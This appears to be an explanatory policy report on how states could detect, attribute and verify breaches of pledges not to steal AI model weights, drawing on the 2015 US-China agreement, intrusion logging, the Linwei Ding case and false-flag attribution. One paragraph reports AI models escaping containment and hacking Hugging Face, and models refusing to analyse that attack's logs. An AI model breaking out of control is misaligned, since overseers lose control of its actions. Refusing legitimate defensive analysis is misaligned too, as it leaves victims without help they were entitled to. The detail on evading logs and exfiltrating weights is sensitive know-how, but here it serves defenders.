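# Detecting and verifying compliance with commitments not to steal AI models

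## What a no-theft pledge forbids and what must be proved

A no-theft pledge is a state's commitment not to steal another state's artificial intelligence (AI) models, and not to knowingly support anyone else who does. The closest thing to a template is the September 2015 agreement between Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that their governments would not steal business secrets by computer to benefit companies. The agreement predates today's large AI models, but its wording fits them fairly well, and it gives a good idea of how much an accuser must prove to establish a violation.

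### Weights, outputs and methods

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, whose values are set by training. In training, the developer's computers repeatedly run the model on huge amounts of text or other data, measure how far its output is from the right one, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training accounts for most of the expense. Running the trained model only requires passing an input through a fixed series of calculations that use the weights. So anyone who has a file of the weights, the fairly short program that specifies the calculations, and enough suitable chips can run the model as well as its developer can, and can retrain it to remove restrictions that the developer built in. A file of a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

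Most users reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send questions over the internet to the developer's servers. The servers run the model and return only the answer, without giving users the weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and a no-theft pledge protects little in those cases. The pledge matters mainly for models whose developers keep the weights secret.

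A rival can copy such a model's weights, imitate the model through distillation, or steal the methods used to train it. Weight theft means copying the weight files, by breaking into the network or through an insider, and it yields an exact duplicate. In distillation, the rival sends many questions to the model through its API and trains another model on the answers. The new model has its own weights and imitates the original more or less well. Training methods include code, the recipe for mixing data, and the knowledge of which experiments failed. Some of this is stored in files, but an engineer can carry much of it to a new job in memory, and a model that the rival then trains from scratch may show no trace of where the idea came from.

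These acts leave evidence in different places. Weight theft may leave traces in the developer's internal systems and later in the copy itself. Any evidence of distillation will be in customer account records. Theft of methods may leave only one suspicious document download, or no evidence at all.

Governments also disagree about whether distillation is theft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that the word is a polite scientific name for stealing, according to *美财长放话* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网 that relayed the *South China Morning Post*. China's embassy in Washington answered that AI developers everywhere, including American ones, routinely use the technique. If a pledge referred only to "theft", the two sides could agree on every fact about a distillation campaign and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the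 pledge. A workable text would have to name distillation as either forbidden or outside its scope.

### The 2015 commitment, taken apart

The commitment is one sentence in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), a fact sheet on the visit. It says that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". Trade secrets count as intellectual property here, and so does any other business information that a company keeps confidential. The pledge covers theft committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same words in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), so the two governments at least shared an English text.

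An accuser who relies on that sentence must prove that someone took protected information, who did it, that the other state directed or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was commercial.

The developer has to show that the weights were copied out of its systems, because an intruder who reached the server that held them did not necessarily take them. It is easier to show that the weights are protected information. A file that a company spends heavily to create and works to keep secret is confidential business information on any ordinary reading, however courts rule on copyright in a list of numbers.

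The thief's identity matters because the pledge binds only the two governments. A criminal gang, a third country or a company acting on its own can steal a model without either government violating the pledge. Even if a developer knows exactly what it lost and when, it has no case against a government until someone can identify the thief and connect the thief to officials.

That connection can take two forms under the 2015 wording. "Conduct" covers a state's own officers and, presumably, contractors who work to their orders. "Knowingly support" extends to hackers outside the government whom officials pay, equip or shelter. Support is harder to prove because proof depends on payments, messages and what particular officials knew at the time, and the victim's network holds almost no evidence of these.

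Purpose may be the most awkward requirement for AI. The sentence does not cover espionage for military or security ends. An army that steals a model for its own planning, or an intelligence service that steals a rival's model to study what it can do to the service's networks, can argue that it did not violate the pledge. The commercial motive for stealing a wind turbine blueprint is fairly plain, but a general-purpose AI model can draft advertisements and look for flaws in software with the same weights, so what was stolen is weak evidence of why. What happens to the copy afterwards is better evidence, though still indirect. An agency might take a model for its own use and give it to a company a year later, and the accuser would then have to argue about what the agency intended at the start.

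### How one phrase changes the evidence

The White House published a second version of the promise on the same day, in its fact sheet *U.S.-China Economic Relations* (2015). In it, the two countries affirm that states should not conduct or knowingly support "misappropriation of intellectual property" to give their companies an advantage. This version omits the phrase "cyber-enabled" used in the first. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also published this version, in a different part of its list.

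Leaving out the phrase "cyber-enabled" matters for AI models because the pledge then covers theft by any route. Suppose a foreign service recruits an employee, who copies the weights onto a drive and carries it out of the building. Under the "cyber-enabled" wording, the accused state can reply that nobody hacked anything, and the dispute becomes whether copying a file at one's own desk is a cyber operation. Without the phrase, the insider's testimony could serve as evidence in place of network records, as could a matching model in the rival's hands together with proof of the recruitment.

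"Misappropriation" is also a broader term than "theft". In trade secret law, it usually covers the use of a secret by someone who knows that another person obtained it improperly. On that reading, a state that helped a company exploit a model stolen by somebody else would be in violation, and evidence from the company's products would count for more. The text also says that companies, as well as states, should not use illegal methods for commercial gain, so an accuser would not have to prove a link to a government, though it leaves open whose law decides what is illegal. But this version is a weaker promise, because it states a principle about what states "should not" do, while the sentence about cyber-enabled theft says what the two governments "will" refrain from.

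The words "knowingly support" also affect what must be proved. Without them, the pledge would cover only operations by the state itself, and the accuser would need evidence of orders. If only "knowingly" were removed, the accuser would have much less to prove. It might be enough that a company ran the stolen model in a computing centre that the government subsidised, whether or not any official knew what was running there. That would be much less fair, and governments seem unlikely to sign it.

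Requests for information can provide indirect evidence of what a government knew. In 2015 the two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity in good time, and to cooperate with requests to investigate it. If one government sends the other a dossier that names a hacking group, and the group keeps working with official help, the second government will find it hard to claim it didn't know. A refusal to answer is also easy to document, but on its own it proves only a lack of cooperation.

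A pledge could also drop the commercial-purpose clause and forbid any theft of AI models. The accuser would no longer have to prove a motive, but its own intelligence services would have to follow the same rule, which is presumably one reason the 2015 text includes the clause.

### Detection, attribution and verification

Public debate often confuses detection, attribution and verification. Detection is finding out that a theft has happened, for instance when a developer discovers that its weight files have left the network. Attribution is identifying who carried out an intrusion and on whose behalf. Verification is judging whether the other state is keeping its promise.

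Detection and attribution start from an incident, but verification also has to account for periods without one. If no developer reports a theft for a year, the rival may have honoured the pledge, or its operators may have become better at hiding, and the lack of reports does not show which. A state can therefore be good at catching individual thefts and still be unable to say with confidence that the other side complies.

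The 2015 arrangement did little about this. It set up a twice-yearly ministerial-level dialogue to review how promptly and how well each side answered requests, and a hotline for problems that arose in answering them. It provided for no inspections, no agreed standard of evidence and no body to rule on an alleged breach, so each government had to judge the other using whatever its own agencies and companies could find.

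### What the United States and China have promised about AI

As of early December 2026, the United States and China appear to have no public pledge that specifically covers the theft of AI models. However, Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, had already accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI, as Axios reported in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

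Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings produced trade arrangements and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. China's list of eight results from the Washington meeting, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an item that sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communication about AI incidents, but no item mentions theft.

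The incident channel is the nearest thing to a relevant mechanism. The White House fact sheet does not define "incident", as Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to report. A government might conceivably use the channel to raise the theft of a model, but nothing published obliges the other government to investigate. Kratsios also warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which suggests that Washington has little interest in outside inspectors.

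The Shenzhen meeting changed little on model theft. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover pre-release testing of advanced models and human control over them, as Reuters reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi's remarks on AI concern safety risks and human control. The agency's longer Chinese report, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as a field for cooperation. Neither account mentions theft. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. It also reports him saying that the two presidents did not discuss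 the spying allegations then surrounding the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry had called groundless. A pledge could still come, because the two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### The order in which evidence appears

If such a pledge existed and someone broke it, the evidence would emerge gradually and be spread across more than one party. The first signs would appear inside the developer's network, such as a login at an odd hour, an employee opening files that the job did not require, or a large transfer of data to an unfamiliar address. Only the developer would see these signs at first, and they would help show whether anyone took the model.

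Security companies and intelligence agencies next look outside the network at the servers that received the data, the tools the intruders used, and any resemblance to earlier operations. This work sometimes takes months and may link the theft to a group and then to a government. Evidence of what officials ordered or knew, if there is any, mostly comes from intelligence collected inside the rival state.

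Finally, the victim can examine products from the rival country. If a company there offers a suspiciously similar model through an API, the victim can send it questions and study the answers. If the company publishes the weights, the victim can compare them directly with its own. A match would be strong evidence that the company holds a copy, and some evidence of a commercial purpose, but the company might have bought the file from a thief with no tie to any government. If a state keeps the stolen model inside a ministry or an army, the victim has no product to test.

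## Detecting a theft at the AI developer

If a rival hides a stolen model, the only evidence of the theft may be in the developer's own records. Most of these records are logs, files in which computers automatically record events such as logins, file reads and connections to other machines. An investigator usually starts from one odd event and works backwards to the break-in. How far back the investigator can trace the intrusion depends on which events the developer recorded, how long it kept the records, and whether the intruder could delete them.

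### From the first login to the last byte

An outside intruder first needs a way in, a step an insider can skip. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025. The most common route was a software flaw, at 32% of intrusions. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones an employee or a help desk and talks someone into giving up access, came second at 11%.

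The login log records the account, time, device and internet address. It is good for detecting a stranger's laptop, but much worse for detecting an intruder who has taken over a real employee's session or an employee who is the thief.

Some break-ins never appear in the login log. Espionage groups like to enter through routers and the gateways that let staff connect remotely, and these devices typically cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a post introducing the same data, adds that the devices have so little storage that investigators often find few traces on them. He also estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before the vendor releases a fix, when few defenders know what to look for.

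Next the intruder has to get from the entry point to the weights. Most accounts at an AI company presumably cannot read the weight files, so the intruder looks for one that can, or for an administrator who can grant permission. Login records on internal servers show which account connected to which machine, and the cloud provider's administrative log shows new accounts, new keys and changed permissions. An engineer's account that suddenly connects to forty machines it has never used is a good lead. But Mandiant found that the intruders who stay longest tend to use real passwords and the administration tools already on the network, so their activity looks much like a system administrator's ordinary work.

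The next step in a theft is reading the files. A storage-access log can record every read, with the account, the file and the time. Cloud providers often leave this logging off until the customer asks for it, partly because the logs are large and cost money to keep. Even a complete log is hard to interpret, because every server that starts running the model legitimately loads a full set of weights, so a read looks suspicious only if that account or machine had no reason to make it.

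Before sending the files, an intruder will often stage them, which means gathering them on one machine, compressing and encrypting them, and giving them an inconspicuous name. Staging leaves traces, such as a terabyte of new data appearing on a disk overnight. But intruders can bypass the logs at this stage too. Many servers are virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical computer under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Mandiant reports that attackers who reach the storage beneath the hypervisor can clone a virtual machine's whole disk without touching the machine's own operating system or security software.

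Network-flow logs cover the transfer out. They list which machine connected to which address, when, and how many bytes went each way, but not the content. With luck, they show a terabyte going to an address that nobody at the company recognises. If the intruder encrypted the files, the flow logs alone cannot show that the terabyte was the weights, so the investigator has to match the transfer's time and size with the file reads and staging. Some companies record only a sample of their traffic. An intruder can also hide the transfer among employees' ordinary uploads by sending the files to a popular online storage service.

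Companies commonly delete logs after 90 days, but intruders can go unnoticed for much longer. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets intruders return to a network at will, Mandiant found that they had stayed for 393 days on average. After a stay of that length, a company that deletes logs after 90 days would have lost its records of the break-in about ten months before anyone looked. Intruders also wipe logs and falsify the dates on files. The usual defence is to send every log entry immediately to a separate central store and to raise an alarm if a machine stops sending. An unexpected gap in the logs is then evidence of tampering, but it doesn't show what the intruder took.

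### How long the copy takes

The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat because it slows down a theft. The transfer time is the size in bits (eight times the size in bytes) divided by the connection speed in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Both times double if each weight takes two bytes. They halve if the thief rounds the weights to half a byte each before sending them, which makes the model somewhat worse.

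The fast copy should be easy to detect. A server that answers users' questions mostly sends out text, which takes very few bytes, so it has no obvious reason to send a terabyte to one outside address in a day. AI companies also move training data in bulk, so an alarm on the company's total traffic would be fairly useless. The alarm has to monitor traffic from the machines that can access the weights. Without one, the developer has less than a day to notice the copying before the theft is complete.

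At 1 megabit per second, roughly the rate of a modest video call, the intruder sends about 11 gigabytes a day. A daily limit high enough not to flag normal work will probably miss this. The defender would have to add up the traffic to each destination over months, and the intruder can spread the files over many destinations. Sending the files slowly does increase the intruder's risk of exposure, because the connection has to survive three months of software updates, password changes and restarts, any of which might break it or lead someone to notice it. But the transfer takes 93 days, so a company that deletes its logs after the usual 90 days would erase the record of the first files before the intruder had sent the last ones.

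All of this assumes that the copy leaves through a connection that the developer monitors. But developers often also keep copies of their weights with cloud providers, which run the model for customers in many data centres. An intruder who gained access to one of those copies could move it to another account inside the provider's network. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would take about 13 minutes, and none of the data would cross the developer's own network. The evidence would be in the provider's logs, which the developer might have to request.

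An insider who is allowed to read the weights can copy them to a portable drive. At one gigabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. Network flow logs don't record the copying. The only trace might be a record on one computer that somebody plugged in a drive, if the company logs that.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Investigators call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. Mandiant measured a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got themselves hired. An intruder who started copying on the first day could send a terabyte in 122 days at about three-quarters of a megabit per second. At 1 megabit per second the copy would take about 93 days, which would leave the typical spy in these cases about a month to find the weights.

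Victims also fairly often learn of a break-in from somebody else. In 52% of the 2025 cases the organisation found the first evidence itself, up from 43% in 2024. An outsider told it in 34% of the 2025 cases, and the attacker did in 14%. Attackers who announce themselves are often after a ransom, and a government that wants to run a stolen model quietly has no reason to announce the theft. Break-ins that outsiders reported also took longer to discover, with a median of 25 days against nine for those that victims found themselves, according to a longform.social repost of an article on the Mandiant figures.

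These numbers probably overstate how quickly defenders detect intrusions. They cover only intrusions that someone eventually discovered and Mandiant then investigated, so the median dwell time leaves out the best-hidden operations. The figures also span more than 16 industries, and AI developers may do better or worse than the rest.

### Linwei Ding at Google

An insider committed the best-documented theft from an AI developer, and as far as the charges show, he took no model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer on the systems that run its AI data centres, and his job gave him legitimate access to confidential files about them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes the theft in unusual detail.

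Google used software to monitor certain data transfers, logged employees' uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and compared where people logged in with where they used their door badges. Ding still uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied the contents of each file into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. During that time, a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer, and he founded his own company in Shanghai.

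Google first caught Ding over a later, smaller upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account. Within six days, Google had noticed and an investigator was questioning him. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the thousand files he had uploaded earlier. He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

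Information from outside the network led Google to the theft. Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. It cut off his access, searched the history of his network activity and found the year of uploads. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the last of the main series. Security footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days when Ding was in China.

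So Google had logged the theft but failed to recognise it. It could find the uploads later because it still had the old records. If it had kept records for only 90 days, a search on 29 December would have reached back only to the end of September 2023, almost five months after the main uploads ended. The FBI later found the files in Ding's personal account, but it had reason to look there because Google had already found the uploads. An alarm set to detect terabyte-sized transfers of model weights would have had little chance of catching the theft, because Ding took documents.

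A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He stole more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips, the networks that connect them and the software that manages them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but left the theft counts in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would. The logs were good evidence of what Ding took, but they could not show whom he meant to help.

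On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined, but reports differ on the amount. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

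The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The engineer was an amateur who used a note-taking application and an account in Google's own cloud. Google has one of the better security teams in the world, but it still took 19 months to find the first upload. An insider with training and help from an intelligence service would presumably be harder to catch.

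### Other breaches of AI developers

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but it did not tell the public or the FBI because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. As a result, outsiders did not learn of the breach until more than a year after it happened.

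OpenAI's private code proved accessible again in 2026, when researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break in and reach it, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). This was a security test rather than a theft, and access to code is not access to model weights, but it shows that outsiders could get fairly deep into the company's systems.

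The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, shows how much a victim may depend on outsiders even after it has found the intrusion. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI said its own AI models had escaped containment and carried it out. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell the victim (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. A developer that suspects Chinese theft might not want to use a Chinese model, and would be wise to find out beforehand which tools will analyse its logs.

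No confirmed theft of a leading developer's secret weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026.

### What a clean search proves

A search of the logs that finds nothing is more reassuring if the search would have caught most thefts. Suppose a developer has some reason for suspicion and puts the chance of a theft at 20%, and suppose its logs would reveal half of all thefts. In 100 such cases there would be 20 thefts, and the search would miss 10 of them. It would also find nothing in the 80 cases without a theft (ignoring false alarms). A theft would therefore have occurred in 10 of the 90 cases where the search finds nothing, so finding nothing lowers the chance of theft only from 20% to 11%. The chance would fall to about 2% if the logs would reveal 90% of thefts, but only to about 17% if they would reveal 20%.

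Nobody has published a figure for how many thefts an AI developer would catch, and what is known about developers' defences against governments is not encouraging. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights, according to a *Financial Times* report of 4 December summarised in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled state hackers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reports the same finding.

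Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but the company's August risk report describes sophisticated insiders, and governments that exploit previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The RAND scale measures protection rather than detection, and a company might be better at detecting spies than at stopping them. But the techniques that get a skilled intruder past the defences, such as using real passwords and unmonitored devices, are largely the same ones that keep the intruder out of the logs.

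Outsiders are less able than the developer to detect a theft. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reports no way to determine whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had stolen weights, but calls it unlikely given the lack of secondary signs. It also notes that weight files are massive and that probably only the victim would notice a theft. However, the files' size helps mainly against a fast copy over a monitored connection.

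The point about the victim seems right, so a government's knowledge of thefts depends a good deal on what companies choose to report. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) describes many AI developers as relative newcomers with little experience of serious espionage. He calls the incident-reporting requirements in California's and New York's AI laws generic, and suggests that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might be able to order the companies to report breaches.

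## Attributing an intrusion to a group and a government

A developer's logs may show a terabyte of weights leaving for an unfamiliar address, but the address identifies only a machine. To connect the theft to a government bound by a no-theft pledge, investigators have to find out which machines the intruders used, which group operated them, and which government directed the group or knew what it was doing.

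Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* uses an invented case to distinguish identifying the attacking computer, the person using it and the party responsible. An attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man in Greece has hijacked. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime gang. At a recent dinner, a friend in Russian intelligence complained to the gang's boss about activity at the American site. Forensic work might trace the attack to the keyboard in Greece, but it could not settle whether Greece, China, the gang or Russia was responsible.

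Attribution usually becomes less certain as it moves from the intrusion itself to the group responsible and then to a government. Rid and Buchanan (2014) point out in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that traces on a machine can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to infer the motive. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, treats the link to whoever directed an operation as the hardest to establish. The guide relies on the intruders' habits, infrastructure, malware and apparent intent, along with reports from outside government. It gives habits the most weight because they are harder to change than tools, though a habit is weaker evidence once a published report has shown others how to copy it.

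### Finding the machines

Intruders rarely connect to a target directly. They go through hop points, which ODNI's *Cyber Threats to Elections* defines as hijacked or rented machines that disguise where an attack began. Investigators trace the chain backwards. A hijacked computer may contain a program that contacts another address, and the company that rented out a server may have payment details and login records. Investigators can demand such records in their own country, but abroad they need the other government's help or have to break in themselves. The trail often ends at a provider that has deleted its logs, or at an address that many customers share.

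The usual mistake is to blame the owner of the last machine investigators found. A related mistake is to rely on old information, since a server that a spy rented in March may be rented by an innocent customer in June.

### Finding the group

Analysts often first identify a hacking "group" as a set of similar incidents, and they draw the boundaries differently. In 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced an advisory on Chinese state hackers whose activity overlapped with what companies tracked as Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA, RedMike, UNC5807 and GhostEmperor. These names don't necessarily cover the same people.

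Malware can link two incidents if few people have the code. Researchers concluded that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available. But some suppliers provide the same software to several groups. If five groups use a tool equally often, finding it gives each a one-in-five chance of being responsible, before any other evidence is considered.

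Working hours are weaker evidence. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they noted that the hackers' systems were active during weekday business hours in Shanghai, with a break at lunchtime. But Taipei, Singapore, Manila and Perth are in the same time zone, and hackers elsewhere can imitate the schedule by working nights. Language settings and slang in the code are also easy to plant. Rid and Buchanan still think such clues are worth collecting to support a case that rests on other evidence.

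Targets can reveal what the intruders wanted. Investigators of one operation found the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue" in its code, which suggested a government customer. The theft of a leading AI model would narrow the list of suspects much less, because almost any intelligence service and many companies would want one.

Operators' mistakes are often the best evidence of who they are. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used website registration data to connect the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. Chen had posted photographs in an album folder named "office", and details in them led the researcher to a Shanghai building that housed a Chinese army unit. Such evidence is hard to dismiss when several sources agree, but online names can be shared, sold or borrowed. Rid and Buchanan report that some leading security companies were sceptical of such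 evidence.

### Finding the government

Code seldom shows who ordered its use. Intelligence agencies have an advantage in finding out because they can intercept calls and emails, recruit informants, and put monitoring equipment in a rival's networks before an intrusion happens. Such monitoring by the United States reportedly helped attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. In the Moonlight Maze case, which came to light in 1998, spies took data from US defence, energy and space agencies. Investigators combined computer evidence with intercepts, human sources and past overhead images of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to Russia with reasonable certainty.

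A company without intercepted communications has to rely on circumstantial evidence. In 2013 Mandiant linked a group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army because the two matched in mission, resources and location. Mandiant acknowledged one alternative explanation, that a secret organisation of mainland Chinese speakers had run a similar campaign for years "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". This is far-fetched, but Mandiant could not rule it out from outside the unit.

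Intercepts and informants can also be wrong, because people boast and informants may say what their handlers want to hear. Analysts fill gaps with what they already believe. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to Shia activists inside the kingdom and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. American investigators could make the same mistake with any competent hacker who works from a Chinese city.

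### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

US intelligence analysts express uncertainty under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ties words to ranges of probability:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
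| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how well supported a judgement is, which depends partly on the number and quality of the sources and how much the analysts had to assume. Someone who has examined a coin carefully can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst with one untested informant might judge it likely that a ministry ordered a theft but have low confidence in that judgement. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

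Analysts also confuse likelihood with confidence. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, found that the original 2007 directive had never defined confidence levels, that agencies used different criteria, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". It also noted that the two measures are not fully independent, since it makes no sense to call an event almost certain but have low confidence in that judgment. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts ODNI's scale for the company's own reports, where high confidence generally means consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps. One contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, doubts that working analysts consult the percentages much.

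The percentages matter most when a case depends on several findings. Suppose analysts put the chance that a certain group took the weights at 90%. If it did, they put the chance that it was working for a ministry at 85%, and if that is also true, the chance that officials knew of the theft at 70%. In the directive's terms, the first two findings are very likely and the third is likely. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.7, or about 54%, which is a roughly even chance. A government could therefore be right to announce that the group very likely took the weights, even though the chance that the other state broke its pledge is only slightly better than even.

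The directive also exempts purely law enforcement information, so an indictment does not have to use these terms. A US grand jury needs only probable cause to issue an indictment.

### A planted trail at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the organisers' Wi-Fi, website and ticketing. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer and soon found that parts of its code resembled tools used by Chinese groups, while the component that wiped files resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group.

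The best clue was the Rich header, a little-known block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program to record which versions of them built it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper exactly matched one from an older Lazarus program. Few people would think to forge this header, so the match seemed to show that Lazarus had written the wiper.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the file. According to the header, the programmer had used tools from the late 1990s, but the code referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out. Someone had evidently copied the header from the Lazarus program. The copying had to be deliberate, so the other Korean clues became suspect as well. When one forger could have planted several clues together, they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single clue.

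The forged header didn't identify the forger. *Wired* recounted in 2019 how Michael Matonis, then at the security company FireEye, examined the infrastructure instead. He traced the booby-trapped documents used in the campaign to related servers and internet domains, and found a link to the 2016 intrusions into US state election systems, which US prosecutors had blamed on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia also had a motive, because its athletes could not compete under their own flag after a doping scandal. In October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks. Russia denied involvement.

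US intelligence officials had apparently reached the same conclusion much sooner. About two weeks after the attack, the *Washington Post* reported that they believed the GRU was responsible, but the charges took another two years and eight months. The Cipher Brief argues that false flags are often meant to make the public doubt the attribution, so that leaders find it harder to respond, rather than to fool intelligence services, which have other sources. A thief who planted another country's tools in an AI developer's network could gain a lot from a few months of public argument about who was responsible.

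### Shared relay networks

Many Chinese hackers now hide behind covert networks of hijacked devices, which is easier than laying false trails. Agencies from ten countries issued an advisory on these networks in April 2026, carried in CISA's *Cybersecurity Advisories*. Most of the devices are home and small-office routers. A hacker's traffic enters at one point, passes through several devices and usually leaves from one in the same region as the target. Weights stolen from a developer in San Francisco could therefore be sent to a home router nearby.

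Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the advisory's lead author, believes that most China-linked hackers use networks of infected devices. One network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. Several groups may share a network, and some networks also carry traffic from ordinary paying customers. An IP address that once reliably identified one group may therefore now match half a dozen users. The devices in a network also change constantly as owners repair or replace them. The advisory suggests that the best-equipped defenders track each network as a hacking group in its own right, which helps with defence but does not show who was using the network on a given day.

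These networks can also expose their users. Investigators who identify the company running a network, or gain access to its management servers, may learn about many customers at once. A Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, controlled the Raptor Train network, for example.

### The sceptics and their critics

According to E-International Relations, two Kaspersky researchers, Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, argued in 2016 that accurate attribution from technical evidence alone is almost impossible, partly because of false flags. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a paper for security practitioners, criticizes the industry's "counterproductive obsession with attribution", which it blames partly on customers eager to accuse someone.

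The usual reply to doubts about attribution is that it has improved a great deal. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* argues that the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to identify the machines behind an intrusion. Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a matter of degree that depends on skill, time and the range of sources, rather than seeing each case as either solved or unsolvable. Lin adds that intruders cannot be sure of staying hidden.

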